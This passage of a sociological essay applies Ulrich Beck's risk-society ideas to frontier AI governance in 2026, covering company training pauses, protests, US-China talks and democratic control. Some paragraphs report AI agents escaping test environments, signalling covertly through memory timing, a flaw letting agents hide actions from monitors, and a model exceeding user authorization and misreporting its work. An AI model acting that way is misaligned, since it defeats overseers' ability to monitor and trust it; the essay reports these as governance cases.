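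OpenAI resumed advanced AI training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. They found several previously unknown software flaws, and in one experiment, agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged information through tiny differences in processor memory timing. OpenAI fixed what it found and decided to train its frontier models on stored copies of web pages instead of giving them live internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes OpenAI calling this "the responsible approach" given the current state of alignment research and monitoring.

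The public learned that training had resumed on October 23, more than three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the day before, METR and Redwood Research, another American safety group, had reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, and OpenAI did not need their agreement to continue.

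OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what a user had authorized and did not always accurately report what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint reports that OpenAI wanted a model that would not give up when a task became hard, but that a more persistent model is also more likely to continue when it should stop and ask.

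Elected officials had a little influence over that decision. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit parent, obtained assurances that a safety committee of its board could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. The European Commission can order a general-purpose model off the European market. But these powers mainly cover releases, and nobody outside OpenAI had a comparable power to prolong its pause in training. California's November lawsuit might change that, since the state is asking a court for an injunction.

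OpenAI's pauses were cautious and expensive, and a company that can stop a training run in an afternoon has an advantage in speed over a legislature. Beck noticed the same directness in medicine, where decisions take effect without the long delay between passing a law and enforcing it. He would object to who took part in OpenAI's decisions. Anyone who thought 11 days was too short to secure the company's systems could only say so 22 days after training had resumed.

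### A company that asks for limits

On September 12, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down to give researchers time to make the models safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which had sped up progress since about the summer. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

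He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as some banks do with resident supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help, since some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

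Amodei also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave time for public debate. This sounds like a request to move decisions out of subpolitics. Yet only the first step took effect at once, because a company could take it alone. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If Musk is right about research, withholding a release protects users, but development continues much as before.

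Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to having him set the pace. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown that keeps companies in their current positions benefits whoever is ahead. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes the same tension, and observes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan in his reply. These motives are a reason to want somebody else to decide how long the pause should be and who has to observe it, though they don't make the proposal wrong.

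Amodei (2026) moved towards accepting this on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

He also revealed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the essay, gives the details. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. No particular incident prompted it. The company has also paused general releases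 of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in November it delayed training anyway. Anthropic deserves credit for the delay, but it also confirms how little outsiders could have learned from the written promise. In both cases the company decided for itself what the circumstances required.

Under a new rule at Anthropic, when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, nobody may use it for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Anthropic set this limit itself and can change it, whereas the British 14-day limit on embryo research came out of a public inquiry and six years of argument, and a scientist who breaks it commits a crime. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

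Anthropic may also lose its position because of the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. Between mid-October and November 18, Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects that large companies with many lawyers would shape the rules and keep newcomers out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is worried instead about too little caution. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small, and he calls Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".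 He says that by staying in front to set an example, Anthropic gets other companies to copy its speed as well as its safeguards. Both critics are disputing choices that Anthropic has so far made alone.

### Employees, boycotts and data centers

"Pacing the frontier" was the title of an open letter by AI company employees in July 2026, before Amodei used the phrase. His September essay links to the letter. Altman said in September that the pace of development had been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks. The employees probably helped put it on the agenda, though the Hugging Face break-in would have prompted much of that discussion without them.

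Employees have more leverage over these companies than most citizens do, because skilled researchers are scarce and can work for a competitor. Amodei says he uses this leverage by asking recruits who were persuaded to join Anthropic by a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

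Google's staff used the same leverage in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, under which Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The protest was subpolitics in Beck's second sense, and it opposed a decision that was subpolitics in his first sense. As is usual with such protests, the result wasn't binding. Google needed no one's permission to drop the promise, and did so in February 2025.

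The 2026 letter is harder to classify because the employees took their case to government. In his 1986 book, Beck already counts critical physicians, chemists and nuclear physicists among the new political actors, so insiders who organize outside parties and parliaments fit his description. But the Brent Spar boycotters wanted Shell to change its mind, whereas the employees used subpolitical means to return a decision to elected officials. That makes sense if competition is the obstacle, because one company's concession to its staff wouldn't bind its competitors, but a law could.

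Consumers have also tried to influence AI companies. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, just after the government fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day. Within days OpenAI added wording to the contract against surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

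This comes closest to Brent Spar, but many of those users moved to Anthropic's Claude. Boycotting one developer strengthened another, which is a poor way to slow the technology down. The protest also had a better chance because users objected to a contract, which a company can amend. A training run is less visible than an oil platform, and people cannot boycott it in time if they do not know about it.

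Street protests have been small. In June 2025 about 60 people demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office with the campaign group PauseAI, because Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing a full safety report. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same complaint. Hunger strikers outside the offices of Anthropic and DeepMind in September 2025 won no concessions.

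Petitions have attracted far more people. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and more than 30,000 people signed. No leading company paused. Amodei now argues that a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how a dangerous one might behave. In October 2025 the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. No major government has adopted the ban. The condition of strong public support would require public consent for building the technology, and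 Beck thought progress had replaced such consent.

Opponents of data centers, the buildings that house the computers for training and running models, have had more tangible results. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American projects that local opposition helped block between May 2024 and March 2025, and $46 billion that it helped delay. It put the combined total for the next three months at $98 billion. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 7 to 0 against a large project, though the developer then pursued it outside the city limits. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centers, and not to ask for local property tax breaks.

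These campaigns are only partly subpolitical. The residents organized themselves, but they won because a developer needs planning permission and elected councils can refuse it. Their complaints are mostly about noise, water and electricity bills, which are within a council's powers. A council has no say over what a company does with its computers once they are running. Citizens therefore have firmer democratic control over the building than over any other part of AI development, and a refusal may just move the project to the next county.

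### Whether the state is really absent

Beck's first sense of subpolitics may excuse governments too easily, because they take part in AI development and have the power to influence it. The US government has set aside $39 billion to subsidize chip factories. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. The government decides which advanced chips Nvidia may sell to China, and in December 2025 it agreed to allow some sales in return for 25% of the revenue. That month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI.

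In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A government prepared to do that to a leading developer could presumably also demand a safety test, but it had made a political choice not to.

The objection applies to Beck's own examples. The West German state funded nuclear research, licensed the reactors and sent police to protect the building sites. Beck knew this, and answered that political institutions end up administering a development they did not plan and cannot shape, and then have to justify it to voters. Parliament may vote on subsidies for microelectronics because it is worried about jobs, without voting on whether to have the technology. Companies decide what to invest in and how to use the results,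 so a minister who funds them is mostly supporting choices they have already made.

This describes well how generative AI arrived. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the technology spread through offices and schools without any government having planned it, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models while it was still spreading.

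Beck's account, in which companies press ahead and governments struggle to keep up, describes the United States in late 2026 less well. In September, several heads of leading companies asked for a slower pace, and the president turned them down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, compares this to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's encounter with President Truman after the atomic bomb. China's state-run Global Times dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The voluntary White House accord that followed at the end of September covers internal controls and auditors but sets no legal limit on the pace of AI development.

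So Beck's answer explains how governments came to deal with frontier AI, but not why the United States still has no limit on the pace of its development. An elected president refused a request for one. The remaining decisions are subpolitical in Beck's original sense. OpenAI chose when to resume training in October, and Anthropic will choose in January whether six weeks were enough. American voters can hold a president responsible for the refusal at an election, but they have no comparable way to hold either company responsible for its timetable.

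## Shared danger: whether AI risk unites people across classes and nations

Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm cannot vote in American elections. Beck thought that dangers on this scale would still give people with little in common a reason to act together. He made two linked claims. The first, which he called the boomerang effect, is that hazards eventually return to those who produce or profit from them, so that wealth stops protecting anyone. The second, which he called the "cosmopolitan moment", is that a danger to everyone forces rivals to deal with one another.

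### Smog and poverty

Beck summed up the boomerang effect as "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". His main example is farming. According to *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, West German farmers used 143 kilograms of artificial fertilizer per hectare in 1951 and 378 in 1983, while grain yields only doubled and potato yields rose by 20%. Their intensive farming was making the soil they depended on less fertile and more prone to erosion. The effect can also reach people through their property, since land near a planned power plant loses value even if nobody there falls ill.

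Beck acknowledged in the same chapter that wealth collects at the top of society and risks at the bottom, because cheap housing stands near factories and well-paid people can choose where to live and what to eat. But he argued that as hazards grow, people lose these private ways of avoiding them, and even rich households have to breathe the same air as everyone else.

Computer attacks sometimes follow this pattern. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread partly through a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. It disabled computers at the American drug company Merck and also reached Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company. The attack therefore hit companies in both countries whose agencies had written parts of the program. But Ukraine suffered most, and Rosneft said it had avoided serious damage by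 switching to a backup system.

Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, argues against Beck's "boomerang effect" that risks rarely come back to harm the people who produce them. He cites Hurricane Katrina, when many poor residents of New Orleans, most of them Black, had no transport out of the city. He also quotes the sociologist Alan Scott's reply to Beck that smog is as hierarchical as poverty "so long as some places are less smoggy than others". Mythen thinks Beck wrongly treated a few extreme cases, such as nuclear accidents, as typical of risk in general.

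The sociologist Dean Curran argued in the *British Journal of Sociology* in 2013 that class matters more as hazards grow. Suppose a rich household can use its money to avoid 80% of the pollution around it, while a poor household can avoid only 20%. With 10 units of pollution, the rich household suffers 2 and the poor one 8, a gap of 6. With 100 units, they suffer 20 and 80, a gap of 60. Both are worse off, as Beck expected, but the gap between them has grown tenfold. Curran's argument fails only for hazards that people cannot avoid by spending money. Beck replied in the same journal that "class" was too soft a category for how explosive inequality had become, but this does not really answer Curran's point about money.

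Another objection is that Beck generalized from West Germany, a rich country with a strong welfare state. In his chapter, he names it as the case he has in mind and says that scarcity still prevailed in large parts of what was then called the Third World. Mythen cites figures from the 1990s showing that 1.3 billion people had no safe drinking water, and suggests they might find it decadent to put technological risks first.

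Beck's 1986 book had already acknowledged that dangerous industries were moving to poor countries, and mentioned Bhopal in India, where gas from an American-owned pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. He later conceded more plainly that catastrophic risk falls disproportionately on the poor. In a 2010 essay he called climate change both hierarchical and democratic, because it deepens inequality, but even the richest become less able to avoid it as the threat grows. This is the most defensible version of the boomerang effect, and applying it means asking how large each harm is and whether money can protect people from it.

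### Which AI harms would reach everyone

Human extinction would be perfectly democratic in Beck's sense. He wrote that nuclear war also destroys the aggressor, so perpetrator and victim become identical. The same would be true of an AI company whose system killed everyone.

Even so, people who face the same danger may disagree about whether to take the risk. If all goes well, the founder of an AI company might gain billions of dollars, while a subsistence farmer might gain a better weather forecast. Both would lose the same thing if it goes badly, so the founder has much more reason to take the gamble.

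A smaller catastrophe would probably look more like COVID-19. The virus put Britain's prime minister in intensive care and the American president in hospital, so it reached powerful people too, somewhat like Beck's boomerang effect. But by the end of 2021, fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries had received a dose of vaccine, while most people in rich countries had. If someone used an AI model to help make a pathogen, there is little reason to expect vaccines or treatments to be shared more fairly.

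The risk to jobs follows a less familiar pattern. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimated in 2025 that 34% of jobs in high-income countries were in occupations exposed to generative AI, compared with 11% in low-income countries. This is nearly the reverse of a pattern in which wealth collects at the top and risk at the bottom. Programmers who build systems that can program face a risk they helped create, which makes them a good example of Beck's boomerang. Exposure is still uneven within rich countries, where the most exposed occupations employed 9.6% of working women and 3.5% of working men, largely because more women do clerical work. These figures measure how much of a job a model might do, not how many people will lose their jobs. Workers also differ in how well they can cope with lost income, and a lawyer with savings can do so more easily than a typist without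 them.

The harm from surveillance rarely falls on the people responsible for it. In December 2025 the British government published tests of facial recognition software that police use to search custody photographs. At one setting, the software wrongly suggested a match in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The officials who buy such a system can see these error rates, but most of them will never be stopped because of a false match.

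Fraud strikes the rich too. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which AI had generated the other participants. Arup carried on with its business, but someone who sends their life savings to a scammer using a clone of their grandchild's voice may never recover.

Governments of poorer countries may see lack of access to AI as a more immediate danger than AI itself. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also encouraged countries to use open-source models. This proposal serves China, since countries that accept it may come to depend on Chinese technology, but it also appeals to what Beck called the logic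 of wealth. Countries that feel they have too little AI are unlikely to join a campaign to limit it.

### Denial, apathy or transformation

In his 2006 lecture, Beck listed three possible reactions to global risk: denial, apathy and transformation. He thought modern culture encourages denial. His 1986 chapter had described how apathy develops: when people cannot escape a danger, they stop wanting to think about it, and society swings between hysteria and indifference. He identified transformation with the cosmopolitan moment.

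Shared danger can transform politics even without goodwill between countries. Beck wrote in 1986 that the life of a blade of grass in the Bavarian Forest had come to depend on international agreements, because acid rain crosses borders and no country could protect its forests alone. He had some evidence for this, since governments on both sides of the Cold War had signed a convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979. Europe's sulfur emissions later fell steeply.

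Mythen doubts that shared danger usually works this way. He argues that the attacks of September 2001 might have led to dialogue, but governments used them to justify detention without ordinary legal rights, wider surveillance and a war. He quotes the geographer Gearóid Ó Tuathail, who observed that governments turn global dangers into "a parade of enemies". This is a fourth reaction that Beck does not list, in which people take a danger seriously and blame it on a rival.

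On September 23, 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council and warned that AI could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. This is close to what Beck had in mind, with rival states hearing about a danger they share. But the briefing did not oblige anyone to act, and the United States and China can each veto any binding resolution. The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. When it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favor and two, including the United States, voted against.

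### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Xi made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a name also used in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Under President Biden, officials had held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed.

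Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger for using the channel would be an agent that gets into computer systems in the other country without permission. For the channel to work, he points out, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify. Without that requirement, American officials could have warned Australia about the Medicare break-in only if OpenAI had chosen to tell them.

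On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in data centers abroad. Such rentals were on course to provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

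Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. He told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not let anything stifle it, though he also called for care with its "bad elements". The same day, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations. The two statements are compatible if he meant that each country should make its own rules, but at home he had refused to slow AI development.

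The meeting did produce one apparent agreement. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary did not mention limits on military systems. Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, or whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the overall operation.

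In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is Ó Tuathail's pattern. The danger may be real, but once officials locate it in the other country's models, it gives companies an excuse, and governments a strategic reason, to build faster.

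### Forced cooperation and ordinary diplomacy

Rivals have long cooperated to avoid accidents. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The American and Chinese navies hold regular talks on preventing collisions at sea and in the air, and they met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. Neither navy has to give up ships to take part. The AI incident channel resembles these arrangements, so its existence gives little support to Beck's theory in particular.

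In a cosmopolitan moment, one would expect shared danger to make governments give up something they want, as they did when they phased out CFCs. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet accepted a limit on its own AI development for the other's sake, and the new chip rules limit only the other side. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

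One would also expect such cooperation to survive disputes over other issues. But China canceled the naval talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The AI talks look similarly vulnerable, because the officials who run them also negotiate trade. The trade truce between the two countries lasts until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the incident channel kept working after the truce collapsed, that would be much better evidence for Beck than anything the presidents said in Shenzhen.

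Danger has arguably already had some effect. The Geneva talks of 2024 produced nothing lasting, but the 2026 agreement on an incident channel followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents by about two months. However, Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and a general improvement in relations could explain the agreement just as well.

Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of talks would take place on November 27. On November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both governments required similar tests at home, each would be restraining its own companies partly for the benefit of people in the other country, which a hotline does not require them to do.

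## Democratic control: who should decide about AI risk

If the United States and China each required tests, somebody in each country would still have to decide which tests a developer must pass and what happens if it fails. Beck and Giddens both thought such decisions too important to leave to experts and companies. But neither wanted parliaments to direct technology in detail, and Beck argued against it.

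### Beck's three futures

In *Opening Up the Political*, the last chapter of *Risk Society*, Beck sketches three ways politics might respond to the power of firms and laboratories, and says they can overlap.

Beck thinks the most likely future is a return to industrial society, in which governments put growth and jobs first and treat new hazards as problems that the next technology will solve. They therefore leave alone the investments that create the hazards, but voters still blame them for the results. Beck complains that governments are held responsible for hazards they do not control, while the businesses that cause them are not. He fears that a sudden shock would then discredit democracy and make people long for a "strong hand".

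Another possibility is to democratize technological development. Parliament could examine companies' plans before they invest, or special "modernization parliaments" of experts from several disciplines could approve them. Citizens' groups could help to set research policy. In a version modeled on the welfare state, governments would insure people against illness from pollution, much as they provide pensions, and victims would not have to prove what made them ill.

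Beck did not favor this plan, though he complained that progress had replaced voting. He predicted that it would obstruct research with bureaucracy, and that the new agencies might become authoritarian in the name of science. He also thought the plan wrongly assumed that modern society has a control center for parliament to occupy. Power has spread to courts, newspapers, professions and citizens' groups, partly because people have made good use of their democratic rights. He writes that if voters elected a leader who held all the power, they would be living in a dictatorship, even though they had elected the dictator.

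Beck's own proposal is "differential politics". Firms and laboratories would keep making their own decisions, but they would have to admit that they were making policy, and they would face better organized opposition. This requires strong, independent courts and media, and legal protection for people who criticize their own profession or employer. In many fields, only someone with technical training can recognize a danger or know how to avoid it, so nuclear physicists must be free to contradict other nuclear physicists. Beck wanted the law to protect the right to criticize as it protects the right to strike. Parliament would set the general legal conditions, defend existing rights and help the parties to agree. He admitted that he could not yet specify the necessary regulations in detail.

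AI companies have shown why such protection matters. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after an outcry. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. California's law on frontier AI now protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such dangers. Beck's right would be broader and cover an engineer on another team who noticed a danger first.

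Beck also wanted "information technology" to oppose information technology. OpenAI and Anthropic came fairly close to this in 2025, when they tested each other's models and published the results. The tests depended on each company's permission, however, so they gave outside critics no right to do the same.

### Open forums and the burden of proof

In "The Reinvention of Politics", his essay in the 1994 book with Giddens and Lash, Beck proposed forums in which companies, officials, experts and citizens would negotiate over a hazardous project. He named five changes they would require. People would give up the idea that officials and experts always know best. Specialists would no longer decide by themselves which groups could take part. Everyone would know that the decision was still open, so that officials could not use the meeting to sell a plan they had already adopted. Private talks would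 become a public dialogue. Finally, the participants would agree on their own rules, such as how to debate and vote, and commit to following them. Beck did not think such forums would reliably produce agreement, but he thought they could bring conflicts into the open before anything was built.

Beck's book *The Reinvention of Politics* places similar hopes in an active civil society with devolved powers. In *Izumitev političnega*, a Slovene translation of one of its chapters, Beck himself asks whether subpolitics stops where the hard questions of power begin, such as the military, economic growth and unemployment, and whether it survives only as long as the state supplies it with law and money. The same doubt applies to AI. A forum of citizens and engineers could discuss a training run for months, but without a statute backing the forum, the company could start the run anyway.

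The other part of Beck's program was to move the burden of proof from the people exposed to a hazard to those who create it. Nobody can prove that an AI model will never do serious harm, so this shift makes sense only with a standard for what developers must show. Drug companies, for example, must show that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks before they can sell it. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Evidence about the dangers that interested Beck is nearly always inconclusive, so this rule may decide most cases.

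Giddens has reservations about the precautionary principle, so he would probably not go so far as to want a general rule that forbids whatever its maker cannot prove safe. He prefers public dialogue. In *The Third Way* (1998), he writes that politicians and citizens should take part in decisions about scientific risk, and he suggests experiments such as citizens' juries. Dialogue might also help authorities who are accused of either scaremongering or cover-up, because officials who have shared their doubts from the start are harder to accuse of hiding anything. They could still be wrong, and Giddens does not say who should decide when the dialogue ends without agreement.

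### Why the public?

*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) applies Beck's idea of subpolitics to the committees that write technical standards for AI and to the procedures that hold developers accountable. In both, data scientists, companies and professional campaigners settle questions of value, such as what counts as fair treatment, and most people lack the qualifications to join in. Bogiatzis-Gibbons is writing about AI that governments and employers already use, though he thinks much more capable systems would make his argument more urgent.

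He takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner two ways in which a technology can be political. It can settle a particular dispute, as when faulty fraud-detection software helps cut welfare spending because people find it hard to appeal automated decisions. It can also fit some kinds of society better than others. Training large language models takes so much computing power that it suits an economy with a few very large companies. Holding a designer to account may come too late to fix either problem. Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but this did not restore the skills social workers had lost through automation.

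None of this shows that the public should make the decisions. Interest rates affect nearly everyone, yet many democracies leave them to a central bank because they don't trust elected politicians to set them. Getting from "these decisions are political" to "the public should make them" requires a further premise about who is entitled to decide. Bogiatzis-Gibbons openly states his premise that people who take part in an activity, use it or are affected by it ought to control it. In *Inclusive Risk Governance*, Renn and Schweizer (2008) start instead from what they call a "normative belief" that involving the people who hold the relevant knowledge and values is the best way to reach effective and fair decisions.

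These premises can lead to different conclusions. If participation is valuable because it improves decisions, evidence that it made them worse would count against it, but if affected people have a right to a say, they keep it even where experts would choose better.

A right for everyone affected to have a say is appealing in the case of AI catastrophe, because the people in danger never agreed to the risk, but it is hard to apply. A catastrophe would affect nearly everyone alive and people not yet born, and no institution can give them all a vote. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that states are very unlikely to let foreigners vote, and that the group of affected people is hard to define and keeps changing.

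The premise also leaves open whether people should decide directly or choose who decides. Voters who can create a drug regulator, change its rules and abolish it have a say over medicines without judging individual drugs. This weaker form of control seems enough to answer most of Beck's complaint that the public had never authorized the people who were changing society.

Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, also treat authorization as decisive. They call an organization a "democratic agent" if it makes decisions on behalf of others with authority that a democratic procedure gave it, directly or by delegation. An "agent of democracy" merely strengthens democratic values such as transparency. An AI company can be an agent of democracy, for instance by publishing its test results, as long as this is not just a way to win customers'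 trust. Even then, it is not a democratic agent, because no democratic procedure gave it authority to decide for others.

States can delegate authority to a private body, as they did in the Geneva Conventions, which give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor compliance with the laws of war. Erman and Furendal think some nonprofit groups may one day receive a similar role in AI, but they consider the prospects for companies bleak. By their standard, METR is not a democratic agent today, regardless of the quality of its reports.

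### Weak and strong control

Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes two levels of democratic control. Weak control covers only the government's own use of AI. The state would have to disclose which systems it uses and why. A specific law would have to permit each important use, such as predicting crime, and a body independent of the executive would enforce the rules.

He models the independent body on a proposal by Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, for a separate branch of government to audit and impeach officials. Taiwan's Control Yuan is a version of this. A similar body for AI could restrict a system or stop its use. Since few countries will rewrite their constitutions to create one, he would also accept an agency whose board the legislature appoints and the government cannot dismiss without good cause.

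Weak control would barely affect the development of frontier AI, because private companies develop it. But it would have changed the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over mass surveillance, because the Pentagon would have needed a law permitting such surveillance, regardless of what Anthropic was willing to sell.

Strong control covers private AI and includes deciding whether to use AI at all in a field such as child protection. A national citizens' assembly would set general purposes and limits, and a successor would meet periodically to revise them. Other bodies would deal with particular fields. One for elderly care might include older people, care workers, care home managers and perhaps the companies that sell them AI. Citizens would not choose training data or measures of accuracy, but their decisions would bind the companies.

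Bogiatzis-Gibbons expects these bodies to decide mostly what people may use AI for, and seldom what they may build. He argues that production is hard to control because building many kinds of model requires only coding skills, a laptop and an internet connection. This is true of a small fraud-detection model but not of frontier AI, which a few companies train on scarce chips in enormous data centers. Controlling what those companies build is probably easier than controlling what millions of people do with the resulting models, especially once anyone can download them. His reasoning therefore supports stronger control over the production of frontier models than he asks for.

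### When companies consult the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic then trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on tests covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability.

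The experiment suggests that ordinary people can write usable rules for an AI model, but it gave them very little power. Anthropic kept using its own constitution for its products, and in 2024 added one principle drawn from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) cites this experiment among others and explains why such exercises rarely disperse power. The company usually chooses the participants and the agenda, then decides what to do with the answers. Anthropic's participants could vote on how a chatbot should behave but not on whether the company should build a more powerful one. Seeking consensus can also hide disagreement. The public constitution left out statements that divided the participants, including some about whether AI should put the common good above individual liberty.

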